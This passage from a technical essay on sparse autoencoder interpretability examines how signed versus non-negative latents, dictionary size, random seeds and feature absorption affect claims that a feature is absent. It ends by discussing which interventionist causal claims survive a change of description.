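of their combined strength, measured as squared length. Exact opposites ($c = -1$) cost nothing. Features at right angles ($c = 0$) cost half. The alternative is to point the latent along $u$ and let it pick up whatever part of $v$ it can, which loses $(1 - c^2)/2$. Packing is better whenever $c$ is below zero. At $c = -0.5$, for example, it loses 25 per cent instead of 37.5. A dictionary short of latents therefore gains by pairing any two features that point somewhat apart and rarely occur together, whatever they mean.

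### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

The same latents behaved much more coherently when the researchers intervened on them. They set each latent to a series of values, from far down its negative range to far up its positive range, while leaving everything else in the activation vector alone. They then recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. The sign-consistency score compares the two extremes:

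$$\text{score} = -\,\text{corr}\big(\Delta^{+}, \Delta^{-}\big).$$

Here $\Delta^{+}$ lists the changes across the vocabulary at the highest value, and $\Delta^{-}$ lists the changes at the lowest. The score is 1 if the tokens that become likelier at one extreme become less likely at the other, in proportion, and −1 if both extremes change the predictions in the same way.

The 146 sign-aware latents averaged 0.83. The average was at least 0.92 at all three places in Pythia, and the lowest average was 0.52, on SmolLM3's attention output. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Intermediate values mostly had intermediate effects.

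A short calculation helps to interpret these numbers. Moving the activation vector a distance $s$ along a direction changes the log-probability of token $w$ by approximately

$$s\,g_w + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 h_w.$$

Only the first term changes sign with $s$, so the score is close to 1 if that term dominates and close to −1 if the second does. Movements of the same length along random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way mainly disturbed the model in similar ways. A score of 0.83 is therefore good evidence that the model's output depends steadily on the latent's direction. It is not evidence about the inputs at either end, since any direction whose first term dominates will score highly, even one that training produced as a compromise between two unrelated features.

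Wieciech and colleagues also tested pairs of latents in the Gated SAEs, matched to be as close to opposite as possible. Driving the two latents of a pair in opposition gave scores between −0.38 and −0.71. They conclude that such a pair does not form a single axis, while a signed latent does. This cannot be true of antipodal pairs in general. If two directions are exactly opposite, moving forward along one is the same as moving backward along the other, so the pair must score the same as a signed latent along that line. The negative scores suggest that the matched directions were not close enough to opposite, or that the output hardly depended on them. The judges also found 63 per cent of these pairs unrelated in meaning, about the same share as for the signed latents.

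The two signs of a latent can have opposite effects on the output without having opposite meanings. For example, if the "known name" latent is negative on French text, the linear reader makes refusal more likely on French text and less likely on familiar names, even though French is not the opposite of a familiar name. Interpreting −0.8 as "the name is unfamiliar" would correctly predict the reader's output but give the wrong reason for it. In trained signed latents, a negative value seems to commonly represent an unrelated feature on the same axis.

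### Dense latents come in opposite pairs

The evidence for two-ended axes is better among dense latents, which are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens and appear in many dictionaries. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied them, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They compared each latent with every other latent by multiplying the cosine similarity of the two encoder rows by that of the two decoder columns, and took the largest product as the latent's antipodality score. A latent scores 1 if another latent points in exactly the opposite direction in both the encoder and the decoder. Scores rose strongly with how often a latent was active, and most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also held in GPT-2 small and in TopK dictionaries.

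*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that the two members of such a pair never occur together, as we would expect if they were the positive and negative parts of one projection. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, which credits the finding to Sun and colleagues, the pairs disappear when the dictionary uses AbsTopK, which lets one latent take either sign.

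Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are by-products of training by removing the subspace they span from the activation vectors and training a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The activation vectors therefore seem to contain something dense. The individual latents are less trustworthy than the subspace, because the workshop paper found that dictionaries trained from different random starting points agree on the subspace but not on the latents inside it. So two researchers studying the same network could find different dense latents off on the same token.

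Some of the axes are easy to understand. Certain latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Every token has a position, so position is never absent, and a latent of this kind is off only because the projection is near or beyond some learned reference level. The combined value of another pair, near the model's output, correlates strongly with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy.

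Other pairs have two ends, but neither end has a fixed meaning. In one text, latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from its search for a buyer. In another, they separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent in turn and asked a language model to judge which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. The judge could not decide in 4 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71 per cent when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues tentatively suggest that the pair marks which of two current topics the text is on, whatever those topics are.

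They could account for less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### When two latents are the best code for an axis

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* explains why dense axes split and sparse ones don't. The argument concerns data that lie along a single line and a non-negative dictionary with an L1 penalty. When the penalty is weak, the dictionary reconstructs every input almost perfectly. An input at position $x_i$ then costs its distance from the decoder's constant $b$, because some latent has to cover that distance. Training should therefore choose $b$ to minimise

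$$\sum_i |x_i - b|,$$

and the value that does so is the median.

If more than half of the inputs sit at one end of the line, the median is at that end and every other input lies on the same side of it, so one latent is enough. Otherwise the median falls inside the range, and the dictionary needs two latents with opposite directions, one for each side. Neither can be active on more than half of the inputs, because no more than half lie on either side of a median. Sun and colleagues' dense latents are within that limit.

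In the running example, changing only the dataset changes which names have their latents off. Suppose that of ten names, six have $t = 0$, two have 0.5 and two have 1. The median is 0, so the dictionary has one "known name" latent, which is off for the six unknown names. Now suppose that three names have $t = 0$, four have 0.5 and three have 1. The median is 0.5, and a constant of 0.5 gives a total penalty of 3, compared with 5 for a constant of 0. The new dictionary has one latent for names above 0.5 and another for names below it. Although the network handles each name exactly as before, an unknown name at $t = 0$ now has the "below" latent on at 0.5, while a fairly familiar name at $t = 0.5$ has both latents off.

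A stronger penalty also creates a dead zone, where inputs closer to $b$ than the penalty weight activate no latent. The antipodal pair is therefore off in a band around its reference level, much like a two-sided signed latent.

In more than one dimension, the dictionary describes the data as rays from a central point, the multidimensional version of the median. For cross-shaped data, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. Opposite arms, like adjacent ones, had separate latents because each arm is a separate ray. On this theory, a non-negative dictionary is expected to use two latents for an axis, since it represents the data as rays rather than axes.

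The theory applies most directly to L1 dictionaries with ideal encoders. Sun and colleagues used JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, which have different penalties, so it is encouraging that their results match the limit of one half, but the match could have another cause.

### Split axes or packed features

The claim that non-negativity splits real axes into pairs of latents holds up best for dense latents, where the pairs are nearly exact, the underlying subspace survives retraining, and the pairs merge once latents can take negative values. But dense latents are a small minority. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents near Gemma's output that promote tokens beginning with a particular letter, and these made up 20 per cent of the dense latents at that layer. That implies about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384, or 0.6 per cent. Merging each pair into one latent would save roughly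 50 latents, far less than half the dictionary.

If splitting were also common among sparse latents, their directions should come in opposite pairs too, but the antipodality scores suggest that they mostly do not. Sparse latents could still represent contrasts like male and female without pointing in opposite directions. A dictionary might have one latent for male words and another for female words, both with a shared "person" component. If that component were as long as the gender component, the two latents would be at right angles, and the gender axis would be the difference between them. A signed latent could represent the contrast more compactly, as in Zhu and colleagues' example, but the dictionary would also need a "person" latent.

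The theory predicts that most sparse features occupy only one side of an axis. A signed latent for such a feature has an unused negative side, and the packing calculation shows why training would put some other feature there. This fits the audit, in which the two sides of a latent were usually unrelated. The artificial data also suggest that crowding makes it harder for signed latents to combine true opposites. With 16 opposite pairs in a plane, fewer than 5 per cent ended up in a single clean latent once two or more pairs were active at the same time. That is far more crowded than any real layer, so the figure probably exaggerates the problem.

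A signed dictionary works well for describing position or entropy, but it is risky to use for deciding whether a concept is missing. If a latent's positive and negative values represent unrelated features, the two can cancel, so the latent is zero even though both features are present. A non-negative dictionary with a separate latent for each feature could show both as active.

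## How the choice of dictionary changes which features are absent

The signed and non-negative dictionaries of the previous section all had a "known name" axis, though they divided it up differently. Another dictionary may have entirely different axes. A feature that is off in one dictionary may then have no counterpart in the other, or it may be replaced by two features that are both on. This can happen even in two dimensions.

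### Turning the axes

Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation vector is the "known name" projection $t$, and the second is 1 when the name belongs to an athlete and 0 otherwise. An unknown athlete then has $x = (0, 1)$, so the linear reader computes $\max(0,\ 1 - 2t) = 1$. The natural explanation is that the "decline" unit fired because "known name" was absent.

We can describe the same vector with axes turned by 45 degrees, $p = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Its coordinates on them are $a = 0.707$ and $b = -0.707$, so neither is zero. A non-negative dictionary would have latents along $p$ and $-q$, and both would be on. Because $t = (a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, the reader computes

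$$\max(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{2}\,a - \sqrt{2}\,b) = 1 - 1 + 1 = 1.$$

No feature is absent in this description. The $p$ coordinate lowers the unit's output by 1 and the $q$ coordinate raises it by 1, so the two effects cancel.

| Coordinate set to zero | New vector | New $t$ | "Decline" output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| "Known name" | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| $p$ | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 2 |
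| $q$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

A researcher who had only the rotated axes would report that one feature suppressed the refusal and another promoted it. The rotation doesn't change the network's output, but it changes which single-feature ablations have an effect.

The sparsity penalty usually breaks the tie in favour of the original axes, which need fewer nonzero numbers, but this depends on the data. If most inputs lay along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the turned axes would be sparser, and the dictionary would describe an unknown athlete as a mixture, even though the reader's weights would be the same.

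### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers often find that one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one, a pattern called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". The first is off on "Louise", although the word starts with that letter. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines a split as a case where the narrow latents together cover about the same inputs as the broad one and hardly overlap. After such a split, the concept is absent only if every narrow latent is off, so a researcher who had found only one of them would conclude too often that the concept is absent.

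Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries contain only finer versions of the same latents. They trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small and moved latents from one to another, a method called stitching. Some latents from a larger dictionary improved the smaller one's reconstruction when added, so they carried information it lacked. Others made reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already had similar latents, and helped only when they replaced them. A cosine similarity of 0.7 with the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary roughly separated the two groups.

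The size of a dictionary affects which features a researcher can report as absent. One study found latents for individual chemical elements in a large dictionary but not in a smaller one. A researcher using the smaller dictionary can't report that the feature for such an element was off, because the dictionary has no latent for it that could have been on.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own, so that only one is active, which lowers the sparsity penalty. To look for such combinations in real dictionaries, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein"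 into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the inputs are famous politicians at $(1, 0)$, unknown athletes at $(0, 1)$ and famous athletes at $(1, 1)$. A dictionary with two latents needs both to represent a famous athlete. A dictionary with a third latent along $(1, 1)$ needs only that one, so its "known name" latent is off, even though $t$ is 1 and this is what keeps the "decline" unit inactive. The combined latent is enough by itself only because both properties have the same strength on every famous athlete. An input at $(1, 0.5)$ doesn't lie along its direction and would need a second latent.

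Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that best suits the task, which is reasonable advice for steering or probing. A claim that a feature is absent should state the dictionary size, because "the known-name latent was off" is true of famous athletes in one dictionary and false in the other.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can also differ. EleutherAI trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160m, using the same data order and changing only the random starting weights (the "seed"). It paired up the latents as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder rows and its decoder columns had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Only 53 per cent of the latents were shared. With a third run, 35 per cent of the first dictionary's latents still had no counterpart.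 Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and many of the unshared latents had sensible interpretations.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 with 96 different seeds and recorded how often each latent of one run had a match in the others. About 52 per cent had a match in at least 95 per cent of runs, while 10 per cent, the unstable latents, had one in at most 5 per cent. The unstable latents fired less often, and mostly on surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. With ten times more training data than usual, the unstable share fell only to about 8 per cent.

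As with the dense latents of the previous section, the runs find the same region of the space but not the same latents inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the runs settle on different axes within the region, as in the rotation example. To check that this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which shared a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, whereas those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. They note that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises in this way. For features that share a plane, another researcher can use a new dictionary to check the claim that the activation vector has no component in that plane, but not the claim that a particular latent was off, because the new dictionary probably lacks that latent.

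Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They pair up the latents of two runs and average the cosine similarities. TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80, though the researchers had picked the training settings that maximised this score. Similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent, so a claim that a common feature is absent is more likely to hold in another run than a claim that a rare one is.

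The two studies differ on which dictionary design is most consistent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed activations less well than TopK dictionaries. Song and colleagues found that TopK-style dictionaries were the most consistent and that ReLU dictionaries had many rare and inconsistent latents. The studies used different models and training settings, and neither result explains the other.

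Which features count as absent also depends on how a study matches latents between runs. Song and colleagues take the absolute value of each cosine similarity, as does *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). A "known name" latent in one run and a latent in exactly the opposite direction in another would therefore count as a perfect match, although the two are never on for the same name. This would be harmless if latents could take negative values, but in these dictionaries they can't.

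Matching directions, signs included, also isn't enough to show that two latents are the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that latents with identical directions may never be active together, and that latents with directions at right angles may always be active together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. For example, a latent for famous athletes and one for famous politicians could both point along "known name". Latents at right angles could always be active together if they represent two properties that always occur together in fixed proportion.

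For a claim of absence, the better comparison is whether two latents switch on and off together. Suvorikova and colleagues measure this with

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_1 h_2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_2^2]}},$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two latents' values on the same token and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. It is 0 if they are never active together and 1 if they are always active in proportion. Applied one pair at a time, this measure runs into trouble with splitting. If a latent splits into four parts that each carry a quarter of its squared activity, its similarity to each part is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. A cut-off of 0.7 would then report that the latent has no counterpart, although the four parts together reproduce it exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by working out how each latent's activity is best shared out among all the latents of the other dictionary,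 which in this example assigns a quarter to each part.

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that aligning each latent's encoder row with its decoder column during training made runs with different seeds more alike. It also reports that the apparent stability of Archetypal SAEs, a design others had proposed as more stable, came from giving every run the same starting weights.

### When absorption happens

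Splitting replaces a general latent with narrower ones, whereas absorption keeps the general latent but leaves it off on some inputs that have the feature, as when the "starts with S" latent was off on the word "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only if feature 0 did, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both directions.

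A short calculation shows why. Let $w_1$ be the direction of the general feature and $w_2$ that of the specific one, at right angles and of length one. The inputs are 0, $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$, because the specific feature never occurs alone. Shi and colleagues describe a family of two-latent dictionaries for this case, indexed by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. We can write such a family with encoder rows $w_1 - \delta w_2$ and $w_2$, and decoder directions $w_1$ and $w_2 + \delta w_1$. On the input $w_1 + w_2$, the general latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

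$$(1 - \delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2.$$

Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty determines $\delta$. If we rescale the second decoder direction to length one, as SAE training usually requires, the latent values add up to $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. An L1 penalty therefore pushes $\delta$ to 1, where the general latent is zero on every input that has the specific feature.

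Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for the reverse loss, in which a general "fruit" latent takes over from the latents for apples, bananas and pears. In their model, each kind of fruit has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is common to all fruit, $r_i$ is specific to one kind and $\alpha$ is the strength of the specific part. An input contains $k$ kinds, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using one latent for each kind costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using only the fruit latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The fruit latent is therefore at least as cheap when

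$$\lambda \ \geq\ \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, this threshold is 1 for two kinds of fruit and 0.67 for four. With only one kind, using the fruit latent instead of the specific one never gives a lower loss. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding, since a token can be only one word at a time and the specific latent for "short" fired instead of the general one. If an activation vector represents several related things at once, the specific latents could be the ones that fail to fire. The same penalty can therefore produce a false absence at either level of a hierarchy, depending on the input.

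When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on artificial data, the switch occurred close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Their evidence from real dictionaries is less direct. In Pythia-160m, the dictionary matched the shared direction of some noun families better than others, in the pattern the theory predicts, including among families they had held back for a final test. But steering the model with a general category's direction had the same median effect as steering with a specific member's direction, so the experiment did not isolate a separate latent for the category.

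The sparsity setting also affects how strongly a zero activation suggests that a feature is absent. Chanin and colleagues compared latents that detect a token's first letter across Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In the sparsest dictionaries, these latents rarely fired on tokens starting with the wrong letter but missed many starting with the right one. In the densest, they missed few tokens but often fired wrongly. A zero is therefore weak evidence of absence in a very sparse dictionary and better evidence in a dense one. The latents did not match a linear probe at any sparsity setting.

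The general latent may also reappear as dictionaries grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries on Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns a whole text into one vector. The table shows, for each prefix, the share of inputs on which their best "starts with a" latent was active.

| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
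| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The middle dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each latent's direction included part of the "starts with a" direction. The largest dictionary had latents for these prefixes too, but also a general "starts with a" latent that rarely missed. The dip went away when the smaller dictionaries could have as many active latents as the largest, so too low a limit on active latents may be the main cause.

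Chanin and colleagues had examined hundreds of dictionaries for the residual streams of language models, the largest with about 65,000 latents, and concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity was unlikely to solve absorption. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their prediction on residual streams, so both groups may be right. A researcher who suspects absorption in a residual-stream dictionary should still compare the latent with a probe.

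### Dictionaries with random parts

Dictionaries disagree about which features are absent, so a test that identifies the good dictionaries would help. The usual tests measure how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, how easy its latents are to describe, how well a few latents predict a known property, and how precisely editing latents changes the model's behaviour. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a dictionary could pass these tests without having found the right features.

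They first made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all from the most frequent, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Most of the features had no latent, so they could never have been "off".

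They then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts kept at or near random values. One baseline had random decoder directions. Another had random encoder rows, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. They report scores close to those of fully trained dictionaries.

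| Test | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variation explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a property from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precise editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any direction orthogonal to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 allows substantial learning. The baseline with a random encoder casts more doubt on claims of absence, because the encoder determines when a latent is on. If latents with random encoder rows can get good scores, a good score is poor evidence that a latent's zeros mark the absence of the concept in its description.

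Agreement between seeds seems to be a better check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, but a much smaller share of latents recurred across seeds. Agreement rules out latents that exist because of the starting weights, though, as Song and colleagues point out, it can't show that a latent's description is correct.

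### Using the network's own neurons

We could avoid choosing a dictionary by using coordinates the network already has. In a block of neurons, the activation function acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating the values before the function and rotating them back afterwards would change the block's output. This makes the neurons a privileged basis, unlike the axes of the residual stream, which we can rotate freely, as in the example with $p$ and $q$.

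The experiments in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggest that many researchers gave up on neurons too early. They had done so because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Earlier comparisons had used the output a block sends to the residual stream, in which the neurons' values are already mixed together. Using the values before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough. With everything else set to its mean, these neurons preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, and setting them to their means removed it. SAE latents did about as well. The benchmark has four sentence templates, so it is weak evidence about behaviour as varied as refusal.

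Neurons in this kind of model can have negative activations, because each activation is the product of two numbers. The researchers therefore described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and the two descriptions are often largely unrelated. One neuron in layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in other languages. Another, in layer 19, is negative on plural subjects in English, so treating its negative values as "off" would record the property as absent when it is present.

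In the neuron basis, a value of zero means that the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, whichever dictionary anyone trains. But Llama's activation function is smooth, so a neuron's value is almost never exactly zero, and the researcher again needs a threshold. The concept may also be spread across neurons. The circuit that outputs Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas has six neurons for "capital" and six for "state", so saying that "capital" is absent would be a claim about all six of its neurons.

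The method for finding circuits can also miss silent neurons on a single prompt. It multiplies each neuron's value by the neuron's estimated effect on the output, so a silent neuron always scores zero, as an inactive latent does in Anthropic's attribution graphs. On a pair of sentences, the method instead uses the difference between the neuron's values on the two, so a neuron that is silent after "The parents" and active after "The parent" can enter the circuit.

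### Features that persist

Peng and colleagues defend trained dictionaries on different grounds. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few features from a large fixed set, with non-negative strengths, and that the feature directions differ enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the vector. They call these features atomic. If $K$ is the largest number of features that any input needs, they prove that the set is unique when every combination of $K$ features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Any other dictionary that describes the vectors exactly with $K$ or fewer active features must then have more entries, and any dictionary with fewer entries must use at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

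If fame and athletic status always have equal strength, one extra latent along $(1, 1)$ covers every famous athlete. But if the two strengths vary independently, famous athletes fill a region of the plane that a single direction can't cover. The sparsest exact description then uses "known name" and "athlete" separately, so the "known name" latent is on for every famous athlete.

Real dictionaries have far fewer entries than there are features. Peng and colleagues also prove that dictionaries this small recover the features that occur most often, and recover more features as they grow. This agrees with the experiments above, in which frequent latents were the ones that recurred across seeds and that SAEs recovered from artificial data.

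Tests of the theory used Google's embedding model and one from Nvidia, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73 per cent for Google's model and 69 per cent for Nvidia's had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. A claim that a feature is absent depends on when latents are active, and when latents were compared on that basis, the figures fell to 60 and 66 per cent. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1 per cent.

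For hierarchies, the theory makes a prediction about absence itself. Let feature $j$ occur only when feature $i$ does, with strengths $z_j$ and $z_i$ and directions $a_j$ and $a_i$. Then for any number $\mu$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \mu z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \mu a_i).$$

The right-hand side describes the same vector with a different direction for $j$ and a different strength for $i$, so neither the direction nor the strength is unique. But when $\mu \geq 0$, each feature is on for exactly the same inputs in both descriptions, so its presence is better determined than its strength.

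Absorption is the case $\mu = -1$. If both strengths are 1, the general feature's strength becomes $1 - 1 = 0$ and its latent is inactive. Peng and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the specific feature can be stronger than the general one, which would make the general feature's strength negative. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data every strength was 1, so the general feature's strength could not become negative and absorption remained possible. Whether the inactivity of a "starts with S" latent on "short" is a mistake that a better dictionary would correct may therefore depend on how the strengths of the two features vary in the network.

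If the assumptions hold, "feature $i$ is absent from this input" means that its strength $z_i$ is zero, regardless of who trained the dictionary. A researcher could get close to this by relying on latents that keep the same pattern of activity across dictionary sizes and training texts. But the assumptions exclude several cases in which absence is hardest to define. Strengths can't be negative, so the theory has no signed axes. Many features lying in the same plane, like those in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, violate the condition on directions. The uniqueness proof also doesn't apply to features if some combinations of them never occur. For example, Gemma seems to represent familiar and unfamiliar names as two features, and no name is both.

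## Which causal claims survive a change of description

Two researchers with different feature dictionaries can explain the same refusal differently. Which of their causal claims have to agree depends on how one description turns into the other. Flipping a sign or changing the units relabels a variable's values one for one, which does little to causal claims. A threshold merges many values into one, which can make causal claims ambiguous. A new set of directions mixes several variables together, which can reverse them.

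The claims at issue are interventionist, meaning they are about what would happen if someone set a variable to a different value. Dong (2023), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, defines the effect of X on Y as the difference in Y when ideal interventions set X to different values. An ideal intervention, a notion from the philosopher James Woodward, overrides X's usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is unrelated to Y's other causes. It only has to be conceivable. For example, physicists can work out what the tides would do if the moon were twice as far away, though nobody can move it.

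A researcher can overwrite any internal value in a neural network, so almost every intervention is feasible. The difficulty is knowing which value sets a feature to "off".

### Relabelling the values of one variable

If a new variable $t'$ is a one-to-one function of the projection $t$, then setting $t'$ to some value writes the same number into the network as setting $t$ to the corresponding value, so everything downstream is the same. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives the example of height, which has the same effects whether it is measured in feet or inches.

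The table shows four labellings of the "known name" projection for the input with $t = -0.8$, where the linear reader outputs 2.6.

| Variable | Value on this input | Linear reader | Output after setting the variable to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known name", $t$ | −0.8 | $\max(0,\ 1 - 2t)$ | 1 |
| "Unknown name", $u = -t$ | 0.8 | $\max(0,\ 1 + 2u)$ | 1 |
| Rescaled, $w = 10t$ | −8 | $\max(0,\ 1 - 0.2w)$ | 1 |
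| Measured from a mean of 0.5, $c = t - 0.5$ | −1.3 | $\max(0,\ -2c)$ | 0 |

The claim "the output would be 1 instead of 2.6 if $t$ were 0 instead of −0.8" can be translated exactly into every row. In the second row, for example, the condition becomes "if $u$ were 0 instead of 0.8". The claim "the unit fired because the feature was absent" cannot be translated this way, because a positive feature is missing in the first row and a feature is present in the second.

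The last row differs from the others because shifting the scale moves its zero. Setting the variable to 0 now means setting $t = 0.5$, which stops the unit from firing. Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results for this reason. If a causal claim specifies both the actual state and the state it is compared with, relabelling cannot change whether the claim is true.

A relabelling must map different values to different values. A latent that flips the sign and then replaces negative values with zero is not a relabelling, because it gives every familiar name the same value.

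### Merging several values into one

A latent with a threshold is off over a range of projections, so the instruction "set the latent to off" doesn't determine which projection to write. Merging these projections into a single "off" state is harmless exactly when they all have the same downstream effects. Otherwise, the result depends on which one is written, and a claim about "the" effect of being off is neither true nor false until someone picks one.

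Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers know only about total cholesterol. The table gives the probability of heart disease in two versions of the example.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, version 1 | Heart disease, version 2 |
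|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In version 1, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a probability of heart disease of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how the diet or drug achieves it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would still produce a single number, and nothing in the trial would show that another way of reaching the same total could have had the opposite effect. Observation gives a third number. In their example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 61 per cent of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease. They suggest that honest answers include reporting the whole range or replying "can't tell".

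In version 2, both routes to medium cholesterol give the same probability of heart disease, 0.3, so total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on another illness, which depends on HDL alone, is still ambiguous, because the probability of that illness could be 0.2 or 0.9. Whether a merge is harmless therefore depends on the outcome being studied. Dong requires in general that an intervention be stated relative to an effect of interest.

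For a network, the outcome is the output of a particular reader. The table shows which outputs of the "decline" unit are possible when a "known name" latent is off.

| The latent is off when | Rectified reader | Linear reader |
|---|---|---|
| $t \le 0$ | 1 | 1 or more |
| $t \le 0.2$ | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 or more |
| $t \le 0.5$ | 0 to 1 | 0 or more |

Only one of the six combinations is harmless, the threshold of zero with the rectified reader.

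Spirtes and Scheines note that methods for inferring causes from data normally assume that exact matches between effects, such as 0.3 and 0.3, do not occur, because they would require a numerical coincidence. In a neural network, however, an activation function that replaces all negative values with zero gives those values identical effects by construction.

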